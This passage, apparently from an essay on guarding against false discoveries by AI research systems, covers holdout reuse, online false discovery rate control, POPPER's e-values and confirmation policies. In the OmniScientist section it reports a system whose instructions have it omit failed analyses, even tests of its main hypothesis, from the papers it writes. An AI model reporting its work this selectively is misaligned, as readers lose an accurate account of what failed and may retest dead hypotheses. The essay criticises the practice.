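1. It calculates the average in both the search data and the reserved data.
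2. If the two are close, it returns only the figure from the search data, which the researcher already has.
3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the figure from the reserved data with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them draw on the budget. The method suits an analyst whose findings mostly hold up, but a search that produces 495 false candidates could exhaust the budget quickly.

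The formal guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose the researcher asks 10,000 questions with a budget of ten, and wants every answer to be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. By the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, the reserved data must contain about 21 million records. If the researcher had fixed all the questions beforehand, about 650 records would be enough by a standard calculation. The theorem covers the worst case, so the method may work with far fewer than 21 million, but a team that uses fewer loses the guarantee.

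Dwork and colleagues also describe a method that returns only yes or no and stops after a set number of yeses. If a system may ask 100 questions and stops after two confirmations, there are only about 5,000 possible sets of answers. If the hundredth hypothesis is false, a threshold of about 0.00001 then limits its chance of passing to about 5%. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) takes a similar approach and suggests using it to confirm hypotheses before publication.

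Thresholdout assumes that the records are independent draws from one population. None of these methods can detect a bias that the search data and the reserved data share.

### Correcting for a list with no end

The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections require the complete list of tests. Statisticians have developed online methods for systems that keep producing hypotheses. These methods give a decision on each hypothesis as it arrives. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews them.

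Most of these methods treat the permitted error rate as a budget. Each test spends part of it, and each discovery earns some back. Discoveries can earn more because the aim is to limit the false discovery rate, and a longer list of findings can contain more errors at the same rate. In one version of a method called LORD, the threshold for test number t is

threshold = γₜ × W + (α − W) × (sum of γₜ₋ₛ over all earlier discoveries s)

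where α is the target false discovery rate, W is the starting budget, and the γ values are shares that add up to 1 and shrink over time.

With Sargsyan's settings of α = 0.05 and W = 0.005, the first threshold is 0.00027. A discovery on the first test raises the second threshold to 0.0025. If the system makes no discoveries, the threshold falls to about 0.000002 by the hundredth test. A test with 80% power at 0.05 has about 3% power at that threshold. If one hypothesis in 100 is true, a system could easily reach this point before it tests its first true hypothesis. Robertson and colleagues call this problem "alpha-death" and note that testing the most promising hypotheses first can help.

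Online methods work better when discoveries are common. Robertson and colleagues applied them to 172,328 tests from a project that disables mouse genes one at a time and measures the effects. The project's own fixed threshold of 0.0001 gave 4,158 discoveries. LORD++, a more powerful version of LORD, gave 8,517, and another method, SAFFRON, gave 14,268. Spending the budget without earning any back gave only 795. Nobody knows which of these effects are real, so we can use the counts to compare how strict the methods are but not how accurate.

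Sargsyan wrote software that makes it impossible to test a hypothesis without updating the budget. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, the false discovery rate was about 1%, against a target of 5%. With a fixed threshold of 0.05 for every test, it was 41%.

The usual proof that LORD controls the false discovery rate assumes independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee to some tests that are positively correlated with their neighbours. The problem is harder when an AI system keeps returning to one dataset, because each p-value has to be valid given everything the system has already learned. It isn't valid if the system chose the hypothesis after seeing related results in the same data. Online control can therefore supplement a protected holdout but not replace it.

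### Combining several tests of one claim

Huang and colleagues designed their system, POPPER, for broad claims that no single test can settle. One language-model agent proposes something that should be observable if the claim is true, and another writes and runs the test. POPPER then decides whether it has enough evidence or needs another test.

Stopping as soon as the evidence looks good would normally produce too many false positives. POPPER avoids this with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the claim is false, so a large one is evidence for the claim. If each e-value still meets this condition given the earlier results, their product also averages at most 1 for a false claim, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. The system can therefore use 10 as its threshold and stop at any time without exceeding a 10% false positive rate.

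To turn a p-value into an e-value, POPPER uses

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

with κ between 0 and 1. The table shows an example in which κ is 0.5. The claim is that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
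| Do variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway? | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Are rare variants in ZAP70 associated with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The product exceeds 10, so POPPER accepts the claim. Huang and colleagues list no p-value for the third test, but their final product implies that the system used 1.

The error guarantee depends on three assumptions. If the main claim is false, every smaller claim that POPPER tests must be false too. The agents must choose each test without knowing its data, so they see only the names and descriptions of the columns. The decision to stop testing can depend only on the results so far.

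The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 genes might be active in the same tissues only because the same immune cells use them, so the second test could succeed even if ZAP70 did not regulate interleukin-2. POPPER uses a language model to screen out irrelevant tests. On the interleukin-2 claims, Huang and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 8% with the screen and 34% without it, against a target of 10%. The screen was somewhat lenient, approving 85% of a sample of proposed tests, while human raters approved 77%.

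Across three benchmarks, POPPER's false positive rate was between 8% and 10% and its power between 58% and 64%. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who tested the interleukin-2 claims did about as well but took nearly ten times as long. Huang and colleagues created false claims by shuffling the columns of real datasets. Shuffling leaves only chance associations, so it removes the kind of misleading correlation that ZAP70 might have. The results show that POPPER controls chance errors, but its error rate may be higher on real data.

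POPPER also depends on valid p-values. When POPPER used a weaker language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, its false positive rate on the interleukin-2 claims was 78%. In the error analysis, misreading p-values was the most common cause of failure, accounting for 36% of cases. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but *Fisher-R1* (2026) still found subtle errors when AI agents carried out well-defined statistical tests.

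The 10% limit applies to each claim separately, so in the example with 9,900 false hypotheses, POPPER could accept up to 990 of them. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to control errors across a whole list of claims. Their AI systems looked for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as a tendency to draw orange cats. Without statistical control, the search methods had false discovery rates of 40% to 95%.

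The team then used half of each system's query budget for the search and half for retesting the findings with new queries. It ranked the findings by e-value and applied a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that works even if the tests are correlated. This lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10% target, but the systems made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same budget. Madras and colleagues recovered some of the lost power with a method that adapts to the number of hypotheses tested.

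This is probably the closest AI equivalent of a GWAS with a replication stage. It works well because a team can run as many new queries on a model as it can afford, so fresh data is easier to get than in most other research.

### Measuring how often nothing looks like something

These methods all start from a p-value, but people often judge AI results by whether they look convincing. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that a convincing result is only as informative as the following ratio:

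evidence = chance of a convincing result if the claim is true / chance of one if it is false

This generalizes the Wellcome Trust consortium's ratio of power to threshold. In a sound GWAS, researchers set the denominator themselves when they choose a threshold, but for an AI system that produces fluent explanations and attractive figures, the denominator is unknown until someone measures it.

Suppose a system produces a convincing result in 90% of attempts when a claim is true and in 2% when it is false. A convincing result from a single attempt multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 45. If the operator makes 20 attempts and shows only the best one, a false claim will look convincing 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰), and the multiplier falls to about 3.

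The choice of criterion can matter just as much. Kamitani and Shirakawa discuss AI systems that reconstruct what a person is seeing from brain scans. An image generator makes realistic pictures even if the scan contributes almost nothing. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, realism is very weak evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. A better test is whether the reconstruction can be used to pick out the right picture from 100 candidates. That might work for 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones, a ratio of 90. The figures are illustrative, and Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that they took the example from their own field.

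Their main recommendation is to run the system on cases where there is nothing to find and count how often it produces a convincing result. This control has to go through the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best output, because testing one output at a time will underestimate how often this happens.

The control also has to preserve any bias. In the example with 10,000 hypotheses, a team could shuffle the outcomes among participants and run both stages again. Shuffling would normally remove the shared bias too, so the team would confirm about 25 claims and conclude that chance was the only problem. A better control would mix in claims known to be false, as Pirastu and colleagues did with their GWAS of sex. Out of 1,000 such claims, two or three would be confirmed by chance alone, and the shared bias would raise the number to about 15. This works only if the planted claims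 are as exposed to the bias as the system's own.

Sometimes nobody can construct a good control. Kamitani and Shirakawa concede this, and suggest combining several imperfect ones to estimate an upper limit.

They also argue that a second AI model adds no evidence if it judges only how a result looks. It has no information about the world beyond what the first model gave it, and it may share the first model's blind spots. If both models mistake 999, a code for missing data, for a real blood pressure, the second will approve the error. A judge from a different model family can help, especially if it has reference answers that the first model never saw. A physical experiment with fixed criteria is better, because the model being tested does not control the outcome.

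### What happens to the failures

Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *OmniScientist*, describe a system that takes raw data, chooses a question, runs the analysis and writes the paper. The system follows several of the steps above. Its software checks that each reported number appears in the output of real code. The correction for multiple tests must include every test the system ran, even those the paper omits. The system may also reach a negative verdict.

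It departs from the procedure in what it reports. Its instructions tell the model to lead with the strongest supported analysis and set aside any that failed, even a test of the main hypothesis. The instructions say of a failed analysis that "the paper does not mention it, it only lives in the trace", which is the stored log of the run. In 36 runs, 265 analyses went into the papers and 67, or 20% of the total, stayed in the log.

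In 26 of the runs, the software sent work back because it still included a non-significant analysis. Li and colleagues describe these cases as attempts to present such an analysis as a finding. That is worth preventing, but the software could have made the system label the result as non-significant instead of removing it. As written, the rule could even exclude a negative control that was correctly non-significant.

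Correcting for the omitted tests keeps the p-values valid, but readers still can't tell that the original hypothesis failed, and others may waste time testing it again. If many teams used the system, its papers would consist mostly of successes, much like the candidate-gene literature. The software could easily fix this by adding a table of the missing results, which are already in the log, to each paper.

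### Confirming now or leaving it to others

The alternative is to publish the system's findings and let other researchers test them. The choice depends on cost, delay, lost statistical power and who could enforce a rule requiring confirmation.

Retesting was cheaper than the rest of an early GWAS, but it is often the most expensive part of a study run by AI. A complete OmniScientist run, including the paper, cost between $0.03 and $4.34, depending on the language model. Confirming the paper's claim could require new patients, animals or months of laboratory work. This expense is the strongest practical objection to built-in confirmation, because a rule that multiplies the cost of a paper a thousandfold will meet resistance.

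If a team leaves confirmation to others, though, someone still has to test the 575 candidates in the example, and a laboratory that picks one at random will waste its effort six times out of seven. Many claims will never get a second test, as happened with many early genetic associations, and an AI system can produce hundreds of claims in a day. A team that must pay for confirmation has a reason to put forward fewer and better claims.

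How long confirmation takes depends on the type of data. Retesting a claim in another biobank may take minutes, while a laboratory experiment can take months. A team could avoid the wait by releasing its complete results immediately and labelling them as preliminary, as the 2007 Working Group allowed in genetics.

Confirmation reduced the study's power, cutting the number of true findings in the example from 80 to 64. If the team had pooled the data from both stages in one test with a threshold of 0.0025, it would have found about 77 true claims and still 25 false ones. Geneticists can safely pool data for common variants because they know how many tests they ran. If an AI system's operators don't know whether it tried 10,000 hypotheses or 100,000, or how many ways it analysed each, they can't set a threshold for the pooled data and have to accept the lower power of separate confirmation.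 A system that runs one fixed test on a fixed list can use a strict threshold instead, as a GWAS does.

Enforcing confirmation may be the hardest part, because journals can require it but people can post AI-generated findings online without a journal. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI systems register each hypothesis in a public, machine-readable database before testing it. Readers could then see how many hypotheses a system had tried before reporting a finding. An operator could still run the tests privately before registering, so a registry would work best with data that don't exist yet or that the operator can't access.

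Organizations that hold data could therefore do more than journals. A biobank could release most of its data and reserve the rest. Teams would submit frozen claims, and the biobank would run the tests, count each team's submissions and publish all the results. This would enforce most of the procedure, but it would cost the biobank money, and any bias in its recruitment would also affect the reserved data.

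Developers could build the record into their systems, as Sargsyan did. Complete records also make outside checks easier. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists who worked with AI auditing agents found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. The agents relied on saved records of each stage of the research. Agents from the same model family as the system they audited could miss the same errors that system missed.

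The GWAS design transfers best to claims about measurable associations that can be checked in an independent source of data, such as a second biobank, a new year of a health survey or fresh queries to an AI model. It is harder to apply to explanations, because several mechanisms could predict the same association. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) stresses that systems that only analyse data have no direct access to experiments. It argues that such systems should be used mainly to look for ways to refute a hypothesis rather than to find more positive results.

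For a claim about a single historical event or a very rare disease, there may be no new data to test it on. The team can still keep a full record, test its methods on planted false claims and look for other predictions that follow from the claim. It should then publish the claim as unconfirmed, because having another AI model analyze the same data would not replicate the finding.
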